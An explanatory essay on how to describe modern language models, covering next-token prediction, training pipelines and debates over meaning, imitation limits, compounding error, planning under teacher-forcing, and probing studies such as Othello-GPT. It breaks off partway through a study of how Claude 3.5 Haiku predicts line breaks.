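# Prediction, agency and general capability: how to describe what modern AI systems do

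## What does it mean to call an AI system a predictor?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Developers begin by training a model on a single task, predicting what comes next in a text, and many people conclude that the finished product does nothing else. The prediction framing is the view that AI systems are best understood as statistical predictors. Other writers describe the same systems as agents, as simulated characters, as a cultural technology like print, or as a form of general intelligence. Choosing among these descriptions takes some knowledge of how the systems work and how companies make them.

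### Tokens, probabilities and samples

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding builds the list of tokens, or vocabulary, from the character sequences that occur most often in a body of text, and gives each token a number. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) says a vocabulary usually holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Some are now larger. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) lists 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest of the team's six openly published models. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than as ten letters.

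The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. It then outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary, as Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might put 8 per cent on "participants", 6 per cent on "women", 5 per cent on "men" and 3 per cent on "students", with the rest spread thinly over many thousands of other tokens.

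To turn the network's list of probabilities into text, a separate step, called sampling or decoding, picks one token and adds it to the input. The network then runs again on the longer input. This repeats until the sampling step picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token, which tends to produce dull, repetitive prose. Drawing at random from the whole list makes the text erratic, because the list includes so many unlikely tokens that some of them keep getting picked.

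Most systems therefore reshape the list before drawing from it, usually with a setting called temperature. If the network gives token *i* a raw score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At other values, the ratio between any two of them is raised to the power 1/*T*. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students" at a temperature of 1, 7.1 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. Users cannot always change these settings. GPT-5, for example, replaced the temperature setting with a choice of how long the model should reason.

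Training needs no sampling of this kind. The training text already contains the right answer at every position, so the only thing to measure is how much probability the model gave it. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one position is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the true next word a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30. For a text of *N* tokens, training tries to lower the average

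L = −(1/N) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

by nudging every weight in the direction that reduces it. Barolo glosses the loss as the model's "surprise" at the actual next token, which is a good way to remember it, though his account has the sampled token compared with the true one. The loss depends on the probability of the true token, whichever token a sampler might have picked.

The logarithm also means that this training favours a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that a phrase continues with "rain" in 70 cases out of 100 and with "snow" in the other 30. A model that puts 0.7 on "rain" and 0.3 on "snow" has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that puts 0.99 on "rain" and 0.01 on "snow" has almost no loss in the 70 cases but a large loss in the other 30, and its average is 1.39. The training target is therefore the whole distribution over continuations,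 not just the most likely word.

### How developers make a current system

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. This stage uses most of the computing power, and the K2 Team credits it with most of the model's knowledge. About ten trillion tokens in the team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that the team's own software pipelines generated them, rather than people writing them.

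A base model is one that has only been pretrained. Few people have used one, and its behaviour is strange to anyone who knows only chatbots. The journalist Kelsey Piper gives an example in a 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She installed the base version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued her sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", then wrote that this imaginary president was elected to Congress in 1887. It did not name Rutherford B. Hayes, the correct answer. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated it as more text to continue and produced a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor and a letter of 1881.

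GPT-2 is old and very weak, as Piper says herself, and her example mixes two effects. The model invented history largely because it is weak, and a better base model would get more of its facts right. But newer base models still tend to continue a question where an assistant would answer it, because in ordinary writing a question is often followed by another question or by more talk about the subject. Barolo gave the same instruction to the base and finished versions of Ministral 3B, a small recent model from the French company Mistral. The base version treated it as text to complete, while the finished version treated it as a request.

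Post-training is everything developers do to a model after this point. In the standard order, it starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used roughly 13,000 such examples, while current systems may use millions, many of them machine-written. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the text to be predicted now consists of the replies a competent assistant would give.

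The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses a different measure. The model produces a whole response, which receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. There is no reference text that specifies which token should have come next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same request, a second network learns to imitate their rankings, and that network's scores serve as the reward. For mathematics and programming, a checker can often supply the reward directly by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code. Reinforcement learning researchers call the trained model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; for a language model, the actions are tokens.

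Actual training pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. Between pretraining and post-training, the K2 Team adds a stage called mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but uses about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected material, including records of AI agents at work. The team then uses reinforcement learning to train five separate copies of its largest model. One copy is trained for search, one for office-type knowledge work, one for tool use, one for scientific reasoning, and one for following instructions while declining what it cannot answer. The team merges the five by a method similar to averaging their weights, then fixes remaining weaknesses with a last round of supervised fine-tuning, which again trains the model to predict text. The team logged 13.3 days for this post-training, with 4.7 spent on reinforcement learning and 8.6 on fine-tuning.

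The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek divides training in a similar way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. A single model then learns to match the output probabilities of all the experts. SK Telecom follows the standard sequence more closely. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning that target instruction following, human preferences, tool use and safety together.

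Users interact with a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Barolo gives the example of a question about today's weather in Vienna, which the model cannot answer from its weights alone. A model trained to use tools writes a short structured request that names a weather function and the city. The harness calls the weather service and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. With more tools and a longer loop, the same system can search a database, read the results and search again. The gain can be large even for a weak model. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, cites a case in which Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, scored 0.83 on a genomics test once it could query public genetics databases, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

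### Lin's minimal model

The genomics case comes from Lin (2026), *Six misconceptions about large language models*, which tries to sort out slogans such as "just autocomplete" and "emergent agents". Lin holds that most of these slogans start from something true but conflate two different things. He proposes a minimal model of an AI product, built on four distinctions.

A deployed system's behaviour depends not only on its training objective but also on post-training, the harness, the instructions that the company puts in front of every conversation, and the way people use the product. Lin illustrates the last of these with two medical trials. In a randomised trial of 2024, doctors with GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that could be chance, although GPT-4 working alone beat the unaided doctors by 16 points. A follow-up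 used the same cases but had doctor and model judge each case separately before the model compared the two opinions. The doctors' accuracy then rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. Knowing that GPT-4 learned to predict text would not help anyone foresee the difference between the two trials.

Lin also distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a user sees. Many chatbots have a bland, careful tone, which has led people to call them the average of the internet. Lin attributes much of this blandness to product choices, such as a low temperature, cautious standing instructions and post-training that favours safe phrasing. The same weights would produce different prose with other settings, so anyone who wants to know what a model can produce has to vary the prompt and the sampling.

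Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the information that training stored in the weights, in compressed and lossy form, and it stays fixed while people use the system. Contextual memory is the current input, including the conversation so far, up to the maximum length the model can take. External memory consists of logs, user profiles and databases outside the model, from which the product copies selected items into the input. If a chatbot greets a user by name a week after she mentioned it, the product has stored her name and copied it into the input, without any change to the weights.

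Lin's last distinction is between competence, the reliable performance of tasks, and agency, which involves beliefs, desires and intentions. Lin would reserve those last three words for carefully specified functional roles. This is sound advice, since a system's fluent first-person talk is weak evidence that it has any of the three. But Lin also states outright that current systems have no unified beliefs or intentions and no human-like understanding, while his conclusion says that the framework does not settle whether they understand or possess agency. The statement in the conclusion is safer, because distinguishing competence from agency does not establish whether a competent system is also an agent.

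### Four claims in one phrase

"It only predicts the next token" can express at least four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim about the system's objective is that developers trained it to predict, so it is optimised for prediction. Training records are direct evidence for or against this, because they show which loss or reward developers used at each stage and for how long. Theory also matters, because a system may need extensive capabilities to meet a simple objective.

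The interface claim is that the system works by outputting a probability for each possible next token and sampling one. Anyone with access to the code that runs the model can check this. Lin accepts the claim even for a system that searches databases and acts on the results, because each call the system makes to the model still produces a next token.

The mechanism claim is that the system turns input into output by matching surface statistics in its training text. The main alternative is that it uses a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the loss function or the output format. They have to look inside the network and intervene on what they find there, or test the system on problems whose answers it could not have copied from its training text.

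Economists have added a fourth version, the economic claim, which is that AI supplies cheap prediction while people supply the judgment. The relevant evidence is about work: which decisions people hand over to AI, which they keep, and who checks the results. Studying the network's internals might not help settle the claim.

A system can fit one of the technical claims without fitting the others. A pocket calculator that put probability 1 on the correct next digit of every sum would fit the interface claim, even though nobody had trained it to predict anything and it contained no statistics about text. A program that learned chess purely by playing for wins, and that gave a probability for each move written as a token, would fit the interface claim but not the objective claim. A table of how often each word follows each pair of words would fit all three. Showing that a modern system resembles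 this table in one respect therefore does not show that it resembles the table in the others.

Public argument tends to shift between these senses. Tyler Austin Harper, in a 2025 article for The Atlantic that Piper quotes, said that language models do no thinking when they write and only make "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Guessing the next word describes the interface, but the contrast with thinking is a claim about mechanism and needs separate support. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could end human life, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact about training. "Predicting tokens requires understanding the world", they write in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It. Both sides could agree on the objective and the interface and still disagree about whether prediction excludes understanding,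 as Harper holds, or requires it. Critics often add the phrase "stochastic parrot", which stands for a more developed argument about form and meaning.

Even careful writers use the words in different senses. Lin says that current models are next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level", meaning in how they are trained and what they output, but he also credits them with rich internal representations. In the terms used above, he accepts the interface claim and most of the objective claim but rejects the mechanism claim. The blogger Scott Alexander draws a similar distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He points out that evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. By analogy, the process that shaped a network need not resemble the steps the network carries out.

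Alexander was replying to readers of Piper's column who had objected to her statement that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors. Piper based that statement on the training that comes after the first stage, so she was talking about the objective. One reader answered that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, because fine-tuning and hidden instructions only shift the distribution. That reader was talking about the interface. The same reader added that nearly all the information in a model is already in the base model, whereas Piper had written that almost all the intelligent behaviour people observe comes from work done after the base model is trained. Both claims can be true, because the reader's is about where a model's information comes from and Piper's is about what makes the model use it.

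## Does training on prediction limit what a system can learn?

If a finished model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, any limit on what prediction can teach may also limit the finished model. Critics have argued for several such limits. Some hold that text contains the forms of language without their meaning, and others that a model trained on human writing can at best equal the writers. A mathematical argument holds that errors must build up in long outputs. More recently, some have worried that training a model to predict one token at a time keeps it from learning to plan.

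### Form without meaning

The best-known argument about meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents that speakers can use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. They argue that because intents concern things outside language, a system trained only on form lacks the information it would need to learn this relation.

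In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk, but when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for comments, it can only say "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to say about ropes and nails. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, O has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, and GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

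In a second thought experiment, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs, and someone then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair and say that this is the point, because the training data lacks what a model would need to pass it. They also consider the objection that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a program should give, so a learner could pick up some of Java's meaning from them. They accept this, but only for a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests.

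Bender and Koller's octopus argument combines a definition with a forecast. If meaning is a link to things outside language, it follows without any experiment that text alone does not supply it. The forecast is that the octopus, O, will be found out, because people constantly think of new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that lacks meaning in their sense need not rely on memorising. If it extracted general rules from the messages, for instance about how sticks and ropes behave, it could answer questions it had never met.

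Bender and Koller discussed machine translation systems trained on separate bodies of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. They wrote that if these systems ever matched translators trained on pairs, either the result would seem to contradict their conclusion that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, or accurate translation does not require understanding. But if any success can be taken to show that the task never required understanding, no behaviour could show that the conclusion is wrong.

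Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell then gave critics the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They ask how big a language model should be, and their recommendations include weighing the environmental and financial costs first and choosing training data carefully instead of taking in everything on the web. These recommendations would make sense even if large models fully understood language.

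In a 2025 passage that The Argument quotes, Harper makes a much stronger claim, that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything at all. Bender and Koller's argument does not support "cannot" or "will not". They limit it to systems trained only to predict strings, and they allow that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or with records of successful conversations. Current systems are not trained only to predict strings. Developers also run the code a model writes and reward the model when the code passes a check, which supplies the link between programs and results that was missing from the Java example.

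Piper's column also describes the kind of task that Bender and Koller's octopus should be unable to do. She was using Claude to modify a video game when the game crashed. She told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found the most recent screenshot, read the message and changed the code, and the game then worked. This is only one anecdote, and Claude may still have no communicative intents in Bender and Koller's sense. But it connected her words to a specific file and fault, neither of which was in the conversation.

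In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) defends the parrot description and extends it to AI agents, which he describes as parrots stacked into a "stochastic flock". He accepts that agents can handle complex tasks and can keep rewriting code until it works, and he warns other critics not to base their case on AI being useless. He worries instead about the consequences of mistakes hidden in code that nobody has reviewed, with nobody accountable for them. For example, a household budget program with one wrong fixed number might work for a single man but cause overdraft fees for a single mother, and a town's rubbish-collection scheduler might send requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. These are good reasons to check the code, but they would apply equally to code from a careless human. He also says that the code is created "without thinking",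 but he gives no evidence for this, and his other objections do not depend on it. His version of the parrot description is a criticism of how companies build and sell AI, and it no longer sets a limit on what the systems can do.

The main reply to the octopus argument is that accurate prediction can require reasoning about the subject of the text. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence and then answers. If the answer is new, a system can predict it only by working out what the professor would think, which requires the ability to reason about physics. Similarly, if O could predict B's replies to new questions, it would have sensible things to say about the catapult. If O fails the bear test, it has failed to predict what B would say. The disagreement is therefore about whether text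 contains enough information about the world to make such prediction possible.

Some early evidence suggested that text carries more than researchers expected. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024) describes a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Radford had not designed the network to track whether a reviewer was pleased or angry, but it learned to do so because the reviewer's mood helps predict the next character. Bender and Koller could reply that this shows only that form reflects meaning, which they always accepted. Researchers have since looked inside networks for richer world models.

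The physics example is also conditional. It describes what a system would need to predict the professor, but doesn't show that training produces such a system. A model can greatly reduce its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common facts without ever learning the professor's physics. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. More recently, The Yale Review reports, he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". The two remarks are compatible, since the first is about a model that predicts well enough and the second is about existing models.

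### The imitation ceiling

Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, but Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that this does not limit the model to human ability, because some text is harder to predict than to write. To write the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, a person can choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the rest. A scientist writing a paper copies the results from the experiment, whereas a model would have to foresee them. Predicting exactly which error a person will make can also take more knowledge than making it.

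AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter article, gives another example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still write case histories of their patients, because they only have to record what happens. A model that learns to predict the next symptom in those histories has to find the pattern in the disease, and it could end up with a better theory of it than any of the doctors have.

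The factoring example also shows that training a model on a difficult task does not guarantee that the model will learn it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously will not factor large numbers. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) mentions a related finding from 2022 by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token of web text. The models of 2022 were still far behind people at many other things, and Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the models' larger store of general knowledge may partly explain their lead in prediction.

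Yudkowsky goes further and claims that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if models ended up thinking like humans. Readers of the post objected that being a human has no fixed difficulty, since more capable people do better at it, and that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a real system reaches. Defenders answered that the post makes a narrower point, that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This point is correct and shows that human text does not impose a ceiling in principle, though it doesn't show how far a real model will get.

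In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people whose games it learns to predict. They trained models to predict the text of human game records from the website Lichess, one character at a time. Each model saw only games by players rated below a cut-off of 1000, 1300 or 1500 (higher ratings mean stronger players). The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and the researchers calculated the model's rating from the results.

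At a temperature of 0.001, at which a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They had beaten every player in their training data. They did so only at low temperatures, for a reason that Zhang and colleagues prove in a simplified setting. If *k* players contribute equally to the data, a perfect predictor learns the average of their move probabilities:

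f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y | x)

where *x* is the position and *y* the move. Sampled at a temperature of 1, this average earns the average of the players' expected scores, which cannot be higher than the best player's score.

Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of six blunders, each 10 per cent of the time. The model also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but 73 per cent of the time at 0.5 and almost always near zero. This happens because the blunders are spread over six moves, so each is less likely than the best move. In the real games, most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment. For the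 1000 model, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data had too little variety. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The researchers found that players in the stronger group chose more similar moves in common positions, which fits this explanation, but three cut-offs are a small basis for a general rule.

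Averaging out errors therefore works only when the right answer is already the most common one. If 60 per cent of players made the same blunder in the example above, a low temperature would make the model play that blunder almost every time. Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. A rating of 1500 is also far below the best chess play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself, beat the strongest engines of its day.

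A full answer to the ceiling argument has to explain how a model could arrive at something that nobody who wrote its training text knew. It might learn from text like the case histories, which record facts about the world that their authors did not understand. It might also combine ideas that different people hold separately. AGI Friday gives the example of the unit distance problem in mathematics, which an AI system solved by applying an idea from a different subfield, though that system had presumably had a lot of training beyond pretraining.

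### Compounding error

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, has argued that they must fail at long outputs whatever they learn. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of being wrong. The probability that an output of *n* tokens contains no error is then

P = (1 − e)^n

If the probability of an error at each token, *e*, is 0.01, an output of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors. At 500 tokens, or about a page of text, the chance is 0.7 per cent. A more accurate model slows the decline, but the probability of an error-free output, P, still falls exponentially as the output gets longer.

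The formula assumes that errors are independent. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which applies it to the steps of a puzzle, calls this a simplification but claims that correlated errors could only make success rarer. In fact, for a fixed average error rate, success is more common when errors cluster. Suppose 100 outputs of 500 tokens each have an error rate of 1 per cent, or 500 errors in all. If five of the outputs contain 100 errors each, the other 95 are perfect. The formula also doesn't need to account for one mistake making the next step harder, because an output with one mistake already counts as a failure.

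It also assumes that no error can be repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definitions by measuring the distance between an output and a reference text so that later tokens never reduce it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot roll back an early mistake by itself. This is right in the narrow sense that an ordinary language model cannot delete a token it has already produced. But it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, so the final answer can still be right even though the wrong token remains in the text.

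Even imperfect correction makes an answer much more likely to be free of lasting errors. If a model repairs 90 per cent of its errors before it gives the answer, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per token, and a 500-token answer has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. If the model repairs 99 per cent, the chance rises to 95 per cent. The formula also treats every departure from one correct text as an error, although most requests have many acceptable answers.

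*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attacks the single error rate. Most tokens, it argues, follow almost automatically from grammar and context, while a few key tokens decide whether the output is right. With *k* key tokens the probability of success becomes

P = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where *e_non* is the much smaller error rate of the other tokens. If a 500-token output has ten key tokens with an error rate of 0.01, and the rest have a rate of 0.00001, it comes out right 90 per cent of the time. This is a better description of ordinary prose, but it does not remove the exponential. If a task twice as long contains twice as many key decisions, the chance of getting them all right still shrinks exponentially unless the model can correct some of them.

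Pretraining alone may not teach a model to correct itself. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) examined why two models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote out the whole number. The models did better on that digit when the earlier digits they were continuing from were correct. Other researchers had found that a network's internal states can reveal that the preceding text is wrong, even when the network wrote that text itself. The paper suggests that a model may detect its own mistake and still continue in the same way, because text that contains mistakes is most likely to be followed by more mistakes. If so, some failures result from the training objective rather than from errors simply accumulating. Training that rewards correct final answers also rewards fixing mistakes along the way, and the agents that Salvaggio and Piper describe do go back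 and correct their mistakes.

### Short-sighted training

Bachmann and Nagarajan think that LeCun overlooks a deeper problem. He assumes that a model has learned to predict each token well but makes mistakes while writing. In that case, a program that checks each step and backs up after an error could correct those mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training on the next token might fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from the true text before it, even where it would have written something else, a practice called teacher-forcing. In some tasks, the true text reveals so much of the answer that the model never learns to work it out.

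Their example is a puzzle on a star-shaped graph. Several paths lead out from a central start node, and the goal is the last node of one of them. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 61, and the two paths are 7→12→40→3 and 7→33→5→61. The correct answer is 7, 33, 5, 61. Only the step from 7 to 33 requires planning, because 7 has two outgoing links and the model has to choose the one that leads to 61. The simple method is to work backwards from 61 to 5 to 33.

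Teacher-forcing makes this method hard for the model to find. When the model has to predict 5, its input already contains the correct 33, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 33. It can predict 61 from 5 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The model soon learns the cheat, and after that it learns nothing about planning from predicting the later nodes.

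Only the first node after the start remains to learn from, and it gives very little guidance. To find that node by working backwards, the model has to get every one of several steps right. If there were ten possible operations for each of five steps, the model would have to search among 100,000 combinations, with no sign of progress until it found the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

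They trained three kinds of model on 200,000 such puzzles, each with new random labels for the nodes. The models were a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained from scratch, the large version of GPT-2, already pretrained, and Mamba, a network with a different design. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape and size, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five.

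Further tests supported the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random neighbour of the start into the answer, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers reversed the answers in training, so that the model wrote the goal first and worked back to the start, even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle. The networks could therefore represent and learn the solution, but training on the answer in its usual order had failed to teach it.

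Bachmann and Nagarajan's remedy is to make the model predict several tokens at once. In what they call teacherless training, they replace the correct answer in the input with identical dummy tokens, which blocks the cheat because the model has to produce the whole path from the graph alone. On some of the easier graphs, the model then solved new puzzles, and it learned the nodes near the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. On most graphs, however, it could not even fit the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, a follow-up from later in 2024, also describes teacherless training as inconsistent, but still treats its successes as evidence that teacher-forcing is to blame.

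The puzzle is a counterexample to the idea that a model trained to predict the next token will learn any task if it gets enough examples. It is harder to say how often ordinary text causes the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it might happen with novels, where an author may have to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that comes first on the page. A model could learn to write endings that fit the earlier chapters without learning to plan those chapters. They have not tested this conjecture.

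The models in the experiment were also small, and they had to name the first node immediately. Since then, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer (chain of thought). A model can then write "61, 5, 33, 7" first and reverse it, which turns the hard version of the puzzle into the easy one. Reinforcement learning would also remove the cheat, because the model continues from its own tokens, and a wrong first node leads to a wrong answer and no reward. But a reward for the final path would help the model no more with the hidden steps than the first node did, so the model would still need space to write them down.

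### What the theorems promise

Several mathematical results favour prediction. The simplest is the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = Π_t P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

For any process that produces text, even a person planning the ending first, some next-token predictor would produce the same texts with exactly the same probabilities. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of behaviour.

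Prediction is also equivalent to compression. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, provided that the receiver has the same model. Apart from the unit, this is the cross-entropy loss for the token, so every reduction in loss makes the compressed text shorter. For example, given a long file of correct sums, a model that has learned to add can give each answer a probability close to 1 and store it in almost no space, while a model that has only memorised some of the sums needs more bits for the others. Compression thus rewards a model for finding the rule behind the data, but does not guarantee that the model finds it. An ordinary zip program also compresses English, mostly by replacing repeated strings with shorter references.

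Other results concern chain of thought. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it outputs a token. If it has to answer at once, it can't solve a problem that needs more steps than that. If it can write down intermediate results first, it makes another pass through all the layers for each new token and can use the results it has already written. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers which generate a chain of thought can express more computations than those which do not. They also cite Eran Malach, one of the researchers behind the chess experiment, who argues that a model can learn some tasks with many steps only if the training text shows each step. In the earlier example, ten possible operations at each of five steps make 100,000 combinations, but a model that sees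 every intermediate result can work out each step separately, which leaves only 50 possibilities to check.

None of these theorems describes a real training run. The chain rule shows that a perfect predictor exists, but puts no limit on its size or the time needed to find it. Zhang and colleagues' proofs about chess assume unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function. Real networks have a finite number of weights, train on a finite amount of text and change in small steps that each reduce the loss a little. The star-shaped puzzle shows how much this matters, since the same networks that solved it backwards learned nothing useful from it forwards. Malach's result also requires the training text to contain the intermediate steps. People have written out many worked solutions, but they usually leave out the false starts and the steps they found obvious, and unsolved problems have no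 worked solutions to learn from.

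## What does a model compute when it predicts the next token?

Researchers have looked inside networks to test the mechanism claim, that a model only matches surface statistics in its training text. They can inspect all of a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, but there are a great many of them and none are labeled.

One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations that seem to carry the fact and check whether the output changes to match.

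### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, combined the two methods on the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The researchers trained an eight-layer network on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, but gave it no rules and no picture of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated legal games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memory could not explain this, because a new network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move still erred only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen.

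A probe on the network's seventh layer identified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2 per cent on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on what the network had learned in training. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, while keeping the list of moves the same. After this change, the network tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

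This probe was itself a small neural network. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, never got below 20 per cent error. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. With the right labels, linear probes work, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to change the predicted moves. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

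Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that next-token training can produce only surface statistics. It is weak evidence about what language models learn, because Othello, unlike ordinary text, has a small, exact state that fully determines the legal moves.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

A later study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model from 2024, predicts line breaks, a literal case of next-token prediction. Old emails, court rulings and program code often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line breaks. This is hard because the model receives tokens, which do not show how many characters they contain. When given prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model was placing the breaks correctly at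 every width by the third line.

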